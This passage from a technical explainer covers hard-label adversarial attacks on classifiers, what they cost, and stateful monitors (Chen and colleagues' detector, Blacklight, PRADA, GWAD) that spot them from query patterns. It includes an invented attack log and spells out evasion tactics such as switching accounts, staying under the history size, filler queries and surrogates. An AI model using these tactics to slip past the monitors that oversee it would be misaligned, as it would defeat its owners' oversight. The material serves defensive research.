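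Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, describe hard-label attacks as repeating two operations: choosing a path and searching along it for an adversarial example closer to the original. Some attacks choose the path at random. Others estimate the boundary's normal vector, the direction perpendicular to it, by sampling. They take a point x_B on the boundary, add N small random changes ηᵢ, and compute

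ŵ = (1/N) · Σ ρᵢηᵢ,

where ρᵢ is +1 if the changed input fools the target and −1 if it doesn't. The changes that cross the boundary point roughly along the normal, and the rest of their movement averages out.

*GeoDA* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) found that very small changes all produced the same answer, because the starting point was never exactly on the boundary, while very large changes nearly all fooled the classifier. The attack therefore uses a size at which the two answers are about equally common, which leaves a tight cluster of inputs with a nearly even mix of answers in the log.

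Such clusters have to be large. If the boundary is flat, an estimate from N queries has a cosine of roughly 1/√(1 + πd/(2N)) with the true normal, where d is the number of values in the input. A thousand queries give a cosine of 0.67 for a 784-pixel digit but 0.065 for a photograph with 150,528 values. Many attacks therefore search only among smooth, low-frequency patterns, which greatly reduces d.

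The queries in a boundary-following attack form a path rather than a cluster. The Boundary Attack of 2017, for example, starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original in small random steps. Many later attacks also use bisection, in which they test the midpoint between an image that passes and one that doesn't, then keep halving the remaining interval.

### A schematic request log

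The invented log below combines bisection and sampling against the linear target from the worked example. Request 1 is the input the attacker wants to get through, and request 2 is harmless. "Step" is the L2 distance from the previous request. The last column is the L2 distance to the boundary, which the target's owner can calculate but the attacker can't.

| Request | Input | Answer | Step | Distance to boundary |
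|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.50, 0.50, 1.00) | flagged | – | 0.87 |
| 2 | (0.00, 0.50, 0.00) | passes | 1.80 | 0.65 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0.50, 0.50) | flagged | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 4 | (0.38, 0.50, 0.25) | passes | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 5 | (0.56, 0.50, 0.38) | passes | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 6 | (0.66, 0.50, 0.44) | flagged | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 7 | (0.61, 0.50, 0.41) | passes | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| 8 | (0.69, 0.47, 0.43) | flagged | 0.09 | 0.05 |
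| 9 | (0.55, 0.45, 0.45) | passes | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 10 | (0.57, 0.57, 0.44) | passes | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 11 | (0.66, 0.52, 0.48) | flagged | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 12 | (0.51, 0.63, 0.91) | passes | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| 13 | (0.61, 0.62, 0.92) | flagged | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 14 | (0.56, 0.62, 0.92) | passes | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Requests 3 to 7 are a bisection, so each step is half the one before. Requests 8 to 11 repeat request 7 with small random changes to estimate the boundary's normal. The attacker then starts again from the original input, moves in the estimated direction, and closes in on the boundary in requests 12 to 14. This reduces the perturbation from 1.07 to 0.95, where the smallest possible is 0.87. From request 5 onwards, every input lies within 0.1 of the boundary.

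The cluster would be much larger against an image classifier. The Sign-OPT attack typically uses 200 samples for each estimate, according to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

### How a flat boundary saves queries

GeoDA and SurFree assume that the boundary is nearly flat around the current point. If it is, one estimate of the normal is useful well beyond the cluster that produced it. GeoDA estimates the normal, moves from the original image along that direction until the label changes, and repeats from the new boundary point. Rahmati and colleagues prove that with unlimited queries this converges to the smallest L2 perturbation, provided the boundary doesn't curve too sharply.

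They also work out how to divide a limited query budget. Early estimates can be rough because there is still a lot to gain, but later ones need more precision. With their settings, the first cluster has 70 queries and each one after it is about 1.4 times as large as the last, so a budget of 1,000 queries is enough for about six clusters.

Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) objected in *SurFree* that the adversarial example doesn't improve while the attacker is filling a cluster with queries to estimate the boundary's normal. SurFree uses no queries for this estimate. It picks a random direction, which together with the original image x and the current boundary point p defines a plane. If the boundary crosses this plane in a straight line, the point on the line closest to x lies on the circle whose diameter runs from x to p, so the attacker only has to search that circle. Moving to a point on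 the circle at an angle θ from p, as seen from x, multiplies the size of the perturbation by cos θ, so an angle of 30 degrees makes it 13% smaller.

SurFree's queries don't form large clusters, but they still lie on short arcs between the original image and the latest adversarial one. Bisection and gradient estimation at the boundary are older than attacks on neural networks. Maho and colleagues trace both to work from 1997 onwards on removing hidden watermarks from images, where the attacker could only query a detector to learn whether the mark was still there.

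### How query budgets have fallen

The Boundary Attack needed more than 100,000 queries per photograph, and Maho and colleagues put the figure closer to a million. HopSkipJump, which added gradient estimation in 2019, reduced this to tens of thousands. GeoDA reduced it to a few thousand, and SurFree to between several hundred and 2,000. By January 2026, Liu and colleagues were discussing budgets of under 100 queries.

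These figures exaggerate the progress because the attacks stopped at different perturbation sizes. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) ran several attacks on the same image classifier until the median perturbation reached a fixed size, either 10 in L2 or 8/255 in L∞. A query counts as flagged here if the target puts it in the class the attacker wants to escape, whether or not a monitor notices a pattern in the queries.

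| Attack | Norm | Median queries | Flagged | Share of queries spent measuring distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 | 9,731 | 4,975 | 98% |
| Boundary Attack | L2 | 4,555 | 3,843 | 0% |
| Sign-OPT | L2 | 2,873 | 1,528 | 23% |
| HopSkipJump | L2 | 1,752 | 953 | 7% |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ | 3,591 | 1,789 | 8% |
| RayS | L∞ | 328 | 244 | 64% |

On this test, HopSkipJump needed about 2.6 times fewer queries than the Boundary Attack. The last column shows what kind of trace to expect. OPT uses nearly all its queries for bisections, while HopSkipJump sends nearly all of its own in clusters. RayS changes whole blocks of pixels at once and checks whether the boundary has come closer.

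A small query budget also doesn't guarantee success. *Back in Black* says SurFree needs 500 queries or fewer, but in Maho and colleagues' own test, 500 queries produced an adversarial image within an L2 distance of 10 from the original for only 44% of photographs. The figure was 25% for GeoDA and 13% for HopSkipJump. With 2,000 queries, the three attacks reached 73%, 70% and 40%, respectively.

The ranking is less clear at larger query budgets. Maho and colleagues found that HopSkipJump produced smaller perturbations than GeoDA after 10,000 queries, but Rahmati and colleagues found the opposite after 5,000 and 20,000. The teams attacked different networks, and one reported means while the other reported medians.

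### Why a flagged query costs more

Counting queries treats them all alike, which makes sense if the attacker pays a fixed fee for each. On a social network, an ordinary holiday photo has no consequences, but an upload that the filter flags as explicit can count towards a suspension. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

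where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. From the published rules of Facebook and X (formerly Twitter), they estimate that c_flagged is 1,000 to 10,000 times c₀. At a ratio of 1,000, flagged queries account for 99.8% of the cost of the L2 HopSkipJump attack in the table.

In every attack that Debenedetti and colleagues tested, the target flagged at least half the queries, largely because the attacks search efficiently. An answer is most informative when the attacker considers both verdicts equally likely, and the target then flags about half the queries. An attacker who sends only queries that are less likely to be flagged learns less from each answer. Debenedetti and colleagues modified existing attacks to make 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, but their modified L2 attacks needed roughly 350 to 1,400 times as many queries in total.

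They also attacked a commercial detector of explicit images. It accepted only ordinary digital images, in which the smallest change is 1/255 of the brightness range, so the attack couldn't use the tiny steps common in research. RayS made 225 queries to reach a median perturbation of 32/255, and the detector flagged 172 of them. Facebook's rules at the time restricted an account for a day after seven violations, so the attack would need about 25 accounts on a platform with similar rules. A modified version made 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged, so it would need about 12 accounts. The detector imposed no such penalty, since its customers pay to have explicit images checked.

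Ordinary queries can also use up accounts. Salmani and colleagues estimate that an attacker on X would lose an account after about 20 posts if half were flagged and the limit were ten violations. Avoiding flagged posts can require even more accounts, because X allows each account 2,400 posts a day. An attack with 100 flagged queries and a million ordinary ones would use up 10 accounts through violations but more than 400 through the daily limit, if the attacker opened a new account each time instead of waiting.

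The estimates of c_flagged are educated guesses based on platforms' public rules, and platforms reveal little about how they enforce those rules. Eykholt and colleagues argue that even the modified attacks are unrealistic, because a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. An attacker who queries the target to label training data for a surrogate also makes flagged queries, since the training set must include examples that the target flags.

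## How a monitor detects similar requests from one source

A query-based attack leaves many nearly identical queries in the target's log, but in a busy service these are scattered among millions of ordinary ones, so the owner needs a program to find them. Chen and colleagues built such a monitor in 2019 and believe it was the first to use past queries to detect someone while they are making an adversarial example. Judging a query together with earlier ones is called stateful detection. Earlier detectors judged each input alone, with little success. The monitor works alongside the classifier without changing it, so the owner can combine it with other defences.

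### How the detector works

For each new query, the monitor does the following:

1. It converts the input into a short list of numbers, called an encoding. Images that look alike should have encodings that lie close together.
2. It looks up the encodings of earlier queries from the same account. If there are fewer than k, it stores the new one and waits for the next query.
3. Otherwise, it finds the k stored encodings nearest to the new one and averages their distances from it.
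4. If the average is below a threshold, it flags the query as part of an attack. If not, it stores the encoding.
5. After flagging a query, it clears the account's history, and the owner takes action, for example by cancelling the account.

If e is the new encoding and e₁, …, e_k are its nearest predecessors, the monitor flags the query when

(1/k) · Σ ‖e − eᵢ‖₂ < τ,

where τ is the threshold. Averaging over several neighbours protects users who happen to repeat themselves. Someone who uploads the same photograph twice produces one distance of 0, but the other k − 1 distances normally keep the average high.

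The monitor can't store every query forever, so Chen and colleagues suggest keeping each query for a fixed time or keeping a fixed number of recent queries per account.

### A worked example with k = 3

The invented request log in the previous section shows an attacker searching for the boundary of a linear target. Each input is only three numbers, so it can serve as its own encoding. Suppose that all 14 requests come from one attacker, that k = 3, and that the owner sets the threshold at 0.2.

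| Request | Stored requests | Three smallest distances | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Fewer than three | – | – | Stored |
| 4 | 1–3 | 0.45, 0.45, 1.35 | 0.75 | Stored |
| 5 | 1–4 | 0.22, 0.22, 0.68 | 0.37 | Stored |
| 6 | 1–5 | 0.11, 0.12, 0.34 | 0.19 | Flagged, history cleared |
| 7–9 | Fewer than three | – | – | Stored |
| 10 | 7–9 | 0.09, 0.12, 0.16 | 0.12 | Flagged, history cleared |
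| 11–13 | Fewer than three | – | – | Stored |
| 14 | 11–13 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.46 | 0.19 | Flagged, history cleared |

The monitor misses requests 4 and 5 because the attacker's bisection steps are still large. By request 6, the average has fallen below the threshold. If the owner cancels the account after every detection, the attacker has lost three accounts by the end of the log.

*Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) points out that this design limits the number of detections. The monitor needs k queries to fill an empty history and one more to trigger a detection, so Q queries can cause at most Q/(k + 1) detections, rounded down. For 14 queries and k = 3, the limit is three, and the monitor reached it here.

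### Why the monitor does not compare pixels

If the owner skipped the encoder and measured the L2 distance between the images themselves, an attacker could make near copies look unrelated with changes that a person would barely notice. For example, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Adding 0.05 to each value makes the image slightly brighter and moves it an L2 distance of 0.05 · √3072 = 2.77. Turning or shifting the image a little can also produce a large distance. The monitor would also have to store every image in full, which takes more space and puts users' privacy at risk.

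Chen and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network as the encoder. They first trained it to classify images, then replaced its last layer with one that outputs 256 numbers. Finally, they trained it on pairs of images to minimise

L = ‖eᵢ − e_p‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e_j − e_n‖²).

In the first term, eᵢ and e_p are the encodings of an image and an altered copy of it. The researchers made the copies by shifting, rotating or cropping the image, changing its brightness or contrast, or adding noise. This term is smallest when the two encodings are identical. In the second term, e_j and e_n are the encodings of two different images, and the term adds to the loss only if they are closer together than the margin m. The researchers set m to √10, or about 3.16. Two such encodings at a distance of 2 add 10 − 4 = 6 to the loss, while two at a distance of 4 add nothing. Without the second term, the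 network could reduce the loss to zero by giving every image the same encoding.

### Choosing k and the threshold

A higher threshold catches more attacks but also flags more ordinary queries. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of the images if a user sent the whole training set in random order. This false positive rate per query is 50 times lower than the roughly 5% they cite from earlier work on detecting adversarial examples.

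They then looked at how the threshold changed with k. At the same false positive rate, a larger k allows a higher threshold, because an ordinary image may have one or two close neighbours by chance but rarely has dozens. Attackers must then space their queries further apart to avoid detection. But a larger k also delays the first detection and takes more computation. The threshold rose steeply until k reached about 50 and very little after that, so they chose 50.

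A false-positive rate of 0.1% per query can still be too high for a service that cancels accounts. If every ordinary query independently had a 0.1% chance of being flagged, an account that sent 1,000 of them would have a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. The actual risk is lower if the monitor stores only a short history, because fewer stored images could resemble a new one by chance, and much higher for a user who sends many pictures of the same scene. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a lower rate may be necessary in practice.

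### Tests on small images

The tests used CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The target classified 92% of ordinary test images correctly and returned only the predicted label, without confidence scores. The attacker had to make it return a specific wrong label without changing any pixel value by more than 0.05.

Chen and colleagues tested two unmodified attacks, the Boundary Attack and NES, which estimates the gradient from clusters of nearby queries. Both eventually succeeded every time. The table gives averages per adversarial example. The third column shows the most detections the monitor can make when k = 50, which is the number of queries divided by 51.

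| Attack | Queries | Queries ÷ 51 | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 325,200 | 6,376 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 14,720 | 289 | 288 |

The monitor made as many detections as it could, apart from rounding. It flagged a query almost as soon as the history was full, cleared the history, and repeated this about every 51 queries. The counts therefore mainly measure the length of the attack and would be almost the same for any monitor with k = 50 that recognised the queries immediately.

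Even a monitor that compared pixels, without an encoder, should have caught both attacks. With the usual settings, the sampled points in an NES cluster lie at an average pixel distance of 0.032 from the image at its centre. The monitor could use a threshold of 5.07 at the same false positive rate, which is about 160 times that distance.

Chen and colleagues also disguised the queries by altering each image before sending it, but even the most effective disguise led to an average of 97 detections per successful attack. The encoder's advantage over pixel distance depended on the strength of the disguise. When NES changed each image's brightness slightly at random, the monitor made 264 detections with the encoder and 263 with pixel distance. With larger brightness changes, it made 481 with the encoder and only 60 with pixel distance.

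Attacks that need fewer queries cause fewer detections. With k = 50, HopSkipJump with an L2 budget would cause at most 34 detections and RayS at most 6, based on the median query counts that Debenedetti and colleagues measured. Those tests used a different classifier and accepted any wrong label, so the figures are only a rough guide. Still, an attacker today could expect to lose far fewer accounts than the 2019 results suggest.

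A surrogate can reduce the number of detections further. Zheng and colleagues tested the same detector against adversarial reprogramming, in which an attacker uses someone else's classifier for a different task. For example, the attacker places medical images inside a computed frame so that a classifier trained on everyday objects sorts them by disease. On one task, computing the frame by queries alone took 110,400 queries and caused 1,810 detections, 84% of the maximum possible for that many queries. An attacker who computed the frame on a surrogate and used the target only to refine it needed 14,400 queries and caused 208 detections, 74% of the maximum. The frame refined from the surrogate also gave slightly higher accuracy, 80.0% compared with 77.5%.

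### What a detection costs the attacker

The monitor doesn't stop an attacker who can open another account, so Chen and colleagues measure its value by what the attacker loses with each detection. If the owner cancels the account every time, an attacker detected 97 times loses 97 accounts. They assume that replacing each account takes some money or effort, such as paying a fee or finding another phone number or credit card, but they don't estimate how much.

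They also consider an attacker who wants to keep a single account. This attacker somehow knows when the next query would trigger a detection and first makes the monitor forget the earlier ones. How to do that depends on what the monitor stores:

- If it keeps queries for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait that long each time. For 97 detections, that adds up to 9,700 hours, or more than 13 months.
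- If it keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones by sending 10,000 unrelated images. Doing this 97 times takes 970,000 queries. At the price Google then charged for its image service, $1.50 per 1,000 queries, this would cost about $1,500. Without the monitor, the best attack would have cost about $20.

Each refill of the 10,000-query history costs $15. An attacker who can open a new account for less than that would save money by abandoning the old one, so the price of an account limits how much the monitor can cost the attacker. Using several accounts at once also lets the attacker avoid most of the waiting.

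If the monitor cancels an account as soon as it detects an attack, the attacker learns which query triggered the detection. Chen and colleagues suggest cancelling accounts only at certain query counts, each 10% higher than the last. The attacker then gets at most 10% more queries from each account, which would reduce the number of accounts the attacker loses from 97 to about 88.

Storage costs the owner very little. Google's service allowed 1,800 queries a minute, so a user could send at most 10.8 million in 100 hours. The encodings of those queries would take up 5.5 GB and cost $0.14 a month to store, and most users would need far less. This excludes the computing time needed to search the history for neighbours, which turned out to be the larger problem.

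### Blacklight: one history for all accounts

Li, Shan and colleagues (2022) objected in *Blacklight* that per-account histories let an attacker complete an attack by switching accounts. In one of their examples, the per-account monitor flagged 6 of an attack's 328 queries, and the target's answers to the other 322 were enough for the attack to succeed. An attacker who knows that k = 50 can also stop after 50 queries on each account and never trigger a detection. For the Boundary Attack, this would take about 295 accounts, only slightly more than the attacker would otherwise lose to detection, and the owner would never learn of the attack.

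Storing every query in one shared history makes searching too slow. Li and colleagues found that comparing one photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with a million others, pixel by pixel, took 23 minutes. Chen and colleagues' encodings are much faster to compare, but checking one small image against a million of them still took 12 seconds. Search time grows in proportion to the size of the history. A user sending 30 queries a second would fill the 100-hour history with 10.8 million queries, and the monitor would then need about two minutes to check each new one.

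Blacklight avoids measuring distances. It cuts each image into overlapping pieces and counts how many pieces match those of earlier images exactly:

1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that small changes usually disappear. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the steps are 50 wide. Before rounding, it adds a secret random number to each value, so that an attacker can't tell where the steps begin.
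2. It writes the rounded values in one long row and slides a window along it, one value at a time. Each window covers 20 values for small images and 50 for larger photographs.
3. It applies a hash function to each window. This turns the contents into a number that looks random. Identical contents always give the same number, but nobody can easily work back from the number to the contents.
4. It keeps the 50 highest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
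5. It flags the image if more than 25 of these also appear in the fingerprint of any one earlier image, whichever account sent it.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 windows. Keeping the 50 highest hashes effectively picks windows at random, but tends to pick the same ones for near copies. The monitor also keeps an index of which images contain each hash, so it can look up the 50 hashes directly instead of searching the whole history.

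This example uses six pixel values, steps of 50 and a window of three, and leaves out the secret numbers. The values 112, 64, 203, 18, 97 and 140 become 2, 1, 4, 0, 1 and 2. The attacker's next query has 115, 61, 206, 16, 102 and 138, which become 2, 1, 4, 0, 2 and 2. All six pixel values have changed, but only the fifth has crossed a boundary between steps, at 100. Two of the four windows, (2, 1, 4) and (1, 4, 0), are unchanged.

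A rough calculation suggests that Blacklight recognises only very close copies of an image. If every value changes by 1 on the 255-point scale, about one in 50 crosses a boundary. If the crossings are independent, a window of 20 values stays the same with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so the two fingerprints should share more than half their hashes. If every value changes by 5, the probability falls to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Attacks produce many very close copies. Across the eight attacks that Li and colleagues tested, the average distance between consecutive queries was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between ordinary images.

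### How the two designs compare

An earlier version of the paper, *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020), tested both monitors against the same five attacks on CIFAR-10. The last three rows of the table come from that test. Figures for the Boundary Attack are in brackets where they differ greatly from the rest.

| | Chen and colleagues | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| History | One per account | One for all accounts |
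| Storage for a million queries | About 0.5 GB | About 2 GB |
| Time to check a small image against a million others | 12 seconds | 4–8 milliseconds |
| Average number of queries before detection | 52–54 | 2–6 (28) |
| Share of the attack's queries flagged | 1.0–1.8% | 96–99.6% (69%) |
| Success rate of an attacker who keeps going after detections | 78–100% | 0% |

Blacklight needs more storage, since a fingerprint of 50 hashes takes up 1.6 KB and an encoding only about 0.5 KB. But it is faster, adding at most 16% to the 50 milliseconds the target took to classify an image. Li and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderation systems process about 300 million images a day. One day's fingerprints would take up roughly 480 GB, which is manageable if the owner clears the history every day or two, as they suggest.

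The comparison of flagged queries is somewhat unfair to a monitor that clears its history after each detection. Such a monitor can flag at most one query in 51, or just under 2%, so 1.8% is close to the maximum. Chen and colleagues designed their monitor to cancel accounts, and the small share of queries it flags matters only if new accounts are cheap.

Blacklight can detect an attack at the second query because it needs only one earlier query that nearly matches the new one. The Boundary Attack takes longer to detect because its early queries are still fairly different from each other.

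High coverage also allows a milder response than cancelling accounts. Li and colleagues have the monitor reject each flagged query, so the attacker gets no answer and a legitimate user loses only that query. In the larger 2022 test of eight attacks on four classifiers, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. Without Blacklight, most of the attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded at least 95% of the time.

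After each rejection, an attacker could wait for the owner to clear the shared history. In the 2020 tests, the fastest attack needed 1,092 such waits on average, which would take about three years if the owner cleared the history daily.

### Ordinary images that look alike

A shared history can cause legitimate users to be flagged, because their queries may resemble someone else's. Li and colleagues tested this with Flickr photographs, collecting 80,000 for each of 20 search words and removing exact duplicates. Blacklight wrongly flagged 0.37% of the images on average, from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". It also wrongly flagged 1.74% of still frames from YouTube videos, again without exact duplicates. This rate seems low for such similar images, but a service that handles a lot of video would still reject about one frame in 57.

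Perceptual hashing is another way to find similar images quickly. A perceptual hash is a short code that should stay nearly the same when someone resizes, crops or slightly edits a picture. Websites use these hashes to find copies of banned images, and *PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) uses them to detect query-based attacks.

A code that stays the same after small edits may also be the same for two different ordinary pictures. When Li and colleagues tried dhash, a common perceptual hash, it wrongly flagged more than 10% of the Flickr images and 67% of the video frames. PIHA uses its own method, so these figures don't show its error rate, but any monitor that tolerates larger edits faces the same problem.

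*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* describes Blacklight and PIHA as fast approximations of a comparison that would take too long to compute exactly. Ideally, a monitor would compare every part of one image with every part of the other and report the smallest distance. That would catch an attacker who moves the important part of a picture and changes the background. But even an exact similarity measure can't distinguish an attacker from a security camera that sends hundreds of nearly identical frames. Some newer monitors therefore use other evidence, such as the directions in which successive queries change, which Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) examine in *Mind the Gap*.

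### Detecting near copies of a text

Li and colleagues also adapted Blacklight to text. They replaced each word with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, rounded the numbers, and then used windows and hashes as before. They tested it on a classifier of film reviews against three attacks that normally need about 540 to 4,600 queries. Blacklight detected each attack at the second query on average and flagged at least 99.7% of the attack's queries. It wrongly flagged 0.49% of ordinary reviews.

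A spammer who edits an advertisement one word at a time would also leave a series of similar messages for a monitor to detect. But an email provider would probably have more trouble with false positives, because newsletters, receipts and password reminders are near copies of one another, while film reviews seldom are. The provider could keep a separate history of test messages for each sender, but a spammer with many addresses could then split the test messages among them.

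## Other signs of an attack in a sequence of requests

Similarity alone can't distinguish an attacker from a security camera, so researchers have looked for other signs of an attack. They have counted queries near the decision boundary, tested the distances between queries, compared the changes from one query to the next, and tracked the target's probabilities over time.

### Queries close to the decision boundary

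The idea of counting queries near the boundary comes from digital watermarking. A watermark is a faint pattern hidden in an image, song or film, often to protect copyright. Attackers query a watermark detector to remove it. In a common design, the detector measures how strongly the file correlates with the pattern and compares the result with a threshold, so its boundary is flat, like the toy spam filter's.

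*Are you threatening me?* (Barni, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues, 2014) proposed two ways to detect such an attack while it is under way, and reported that a few queries are enough. *Smart Detection of Line-Search Oracle Attacks* (Tondi, Comesaña-Alfaro and colleagues, 2017) describes both. One method counts queries close to the boundary. The other looks for queries on a single straight line, as in a bisection. Honest users' files are unrelated, so they should not line up.

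In *Fraternal Twins*, Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) used the count to protect a decision tree, a classifier that tests one feature of an input at a time until the input reaches an end point, or leaf. The inputs that reach the same leaf form a box. BigML, an online service, returned a confidence score with each answer that could show which leaf an input had reached. An attack from 2016 used these scores to copy whole trees, finding the edges of each box by bisection.

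Quiring and colleagues marked a narrow strip, the security margin, along the edges of each box. They set its width separately for each leaf and feature, based on the training data. The monitor then computes

φ = (1/L) · Σ (queries in the leaf's margin / all queries in the leaf),

where L is the number of leaves and the sum runs over all of them. It raises an alarm if φ exceeds 0.3. To simulate honest users, the researchers sent each tree the half of the data they had not used for training, and φ never rose above 0.2. The table shows how far the copying attack got before the alarm, averaged over five runs.

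| Data | Leaves | Queries to copy the whole tree | Queries before the alarm | Leaves copied by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4.6 | 108 | 38 | 9% |
| Car seats | 13.2 | 871 | 148 | 20% |
| Colleges | 18.8 | 2,216 | 244 | 10% |
| Orange juice | 59.0 | 4,804 | 846 | 20% |
| Wine quality | 89.4 | 9,615 | 978 | 11% |

The owner can block the user at that point or start giving random answers. Random answers made the attack search for edges that did not exist, and the researchers stopped it after a million queries.

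In the invented request log from earlier, the share of requests inside the margin rises quickly. If the margin includes every input within 0.1 of the boundary, one of the first five requests falls inside it, then two of the first six, which takes the share past 30%. By request 14 it has reached 71%.

The absence of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulated users all sent typical data. A customer might use a simpler program for easy cases and send the target only the doubtful ones, many of which would fall near the boundary.

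The owner of a neural network can't easily measure an input's distance to the boundary, but can compare the two highest class probabilities. If they are 0.49 and 0.48, the input is probably close to the boundary. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang describe a detector that flags accounts that send many such inputs. They object that the alarm may come too late, since an attacker near the boundary has almost succeeded. The objection is fair for soft-label attacks that approach the boundary gradually. It applies less to hard-label attacks such as HopSkipJump, which reach the boundary early and send most of their queries near it.

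### Distances between queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, argue that margins suit decision trees but not neural networks, whose boundaries are far more complicated. Their own detector, PRADA, needs no information about the boundary. It looks for users who are copying the target, for instance to train a surrogate, and works as follows:

1. For each new query, it finds the user's nearest stored query that received the same class from the target, and records the distance between the two.
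2. It stores the new query only if this distance exceeds a limit, which is the average for that class minus one standard deviation. This saves memory.
3. Once it has more than 100 distances, it drops those more than three standard deviations from the average and tests whether the rest follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.
4. If they fit the curve too poorly, it raises an alarm.

For images, the distance is L2. Juuti and colleagues suggest L1 for malware and decibels for sound.

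PRADA measures the fit with the Shapiro–Wilk statistic,

W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in ascending order, x̄ is their average, and aᵢ are constants based on where sorted values from a normal distribution should lie. W is at most 1, and lower values mean a worse fit. With only three distances, the constants are −0.707, 0 and 0.707. Distances of 4, 5 and 6 give W = 2/2 = 1, while 4, 4 and 6 give 2/2.67 = 0.75.

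The method that Papernot and colleagues used to train surrogates typically produces repeated distances, because it makes each new image by changing an earlier one by a fixed step. If all 784 pixels of a digit change by 0.1, the L2 distance is always 0.1 · √784 = 2.8, which adds a spike to the distribution. Ordinary queries should show no such spikes. Juuti and colleagues expect the distances between ordinary queries to be nearly normally distributed, because distances between random points in a bounded space are. But PRADA measures distances to nearest neighbours rather than between random pairs, so the support for this expectation comes from the experiments.

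The researchers tested PRADA on a classifier of handwritten digits and one of German road signs. PRADA's false positive rate is the share of blocks of 50 ordinary queries in which it raised at least one alarm. The last four columns show how many queries each copying attack made before PRADA detected it.

| Target and threshold for W | False positive rate | Random images, then line searches | Papernot and colleagues' method | Large steps towards random classes | Random colour changes |
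|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | Not tested |
| Road signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 550 |
| Road signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 480 |
| Road signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, without photo series | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

The last row leaves out one kind of ordinary request sequence, the 30 photographs a car takes of a sign as it approaches. These photographs are close to one another but far from those of other signs, so their distances don't follow a bell curve. At a threshold of 0.94, they caused many false alarms. The owner of a road-sign classifier would have to choose between missing one of the attacks and wrongly flagging cars.

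Most of the alarms came soon after the attacker switched from natural images to artificial ones. PRADA has little to detect before then, and the natural images alone may be enough to train an effective surrogate. On road signs, a surrogate trained on five photographs per class, or 215 queries, produced adversarial examples that fooled the target 91% of the time. This test allowed large changes, up to 64/255 per pixel, and counted any wrong label as a success. PRADA's earliest alarm on that target came at query 430.

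PRADA is also vulnerable to filler queries, which an attacker sends only to make the distances look normal again. Juuti and colleagues estimate that hiding an attack takes three to ten times as many filler queries as useful ones. Hiding 1,600 queries to the digit classifier took 14,274. These are minimum figures, because the researchers calculated the distances an attacker would need but did not make images to match. The simple methods they tried for making such images failed. *ES Attack* (2020) reports that PRADA flagged none of the 300,000 artificial images in a later copying attack and was too slow for a commercial service.

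### Changes from one query to the next

Park and colleagues compare the directions in which successive queries change. If δᵢ = xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁ is the change from one query to the next, their score, Delta Similarity, is the cosine of the angle between two successive changes:

DS = (δᵢ₋₁·δᵢ) / (‖δᵢ₋₁‖₂ · ‖δᵢ‖₂).

A score of +1 means the input kept moving in the same direction, and −1 means it reversed direction. The bisection in the invented log (requests 3 to 7) gives scores of −1, −1, −1, +1 and −1.

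Clusters of queries also have a typical score. HopSkipJump adds random vectors u₁, u₂ and u₃ to the same image. When the image has thousands of pixels, these vectors are almost perpendicular and have nearly the same length r. The changes between consecutive queries, u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂, each have a length of about √2 · r, and their dot product is about −r², so the score is about −r²/(2r²) = −0.5. NES adds a random vector, subtracts the same one, and then adds a new one, which gives a score of about −0.707.

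Scores for ordinary CIFAR-10 images average −0.49, because unrelated images differ from their common average in roughly the way that random vectors do, so a score near −0.5 alone doesn't indicate an attack. But attack scores cluster in narrow peaks, while scores for ordinary images vary widely. The detector, GWAD, therefore sorts the latest 256 scores into a 201-bin histogram, and a small neural network classifies the histogram as ordinary traffic or one of six known attacks.

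The table shows how often GWAD detected an attack in progress, as a percentage of checks at 500 random points in each attack. SimBA changes one pixel at a time, and Sign-Flip randomly reverses the direction of some of the changes.

| Attack | Photographs (ImageNet) | Small images (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 100.00% | 99.99% |
| NES | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| SimBA | 100.00% | 100.00% |
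| Sign-OPT | 99.92% | 100.00% |
| Sign-Flip | 99.42% | 100.00% |
| Boundary Attack | 99.70% | 99.56% |

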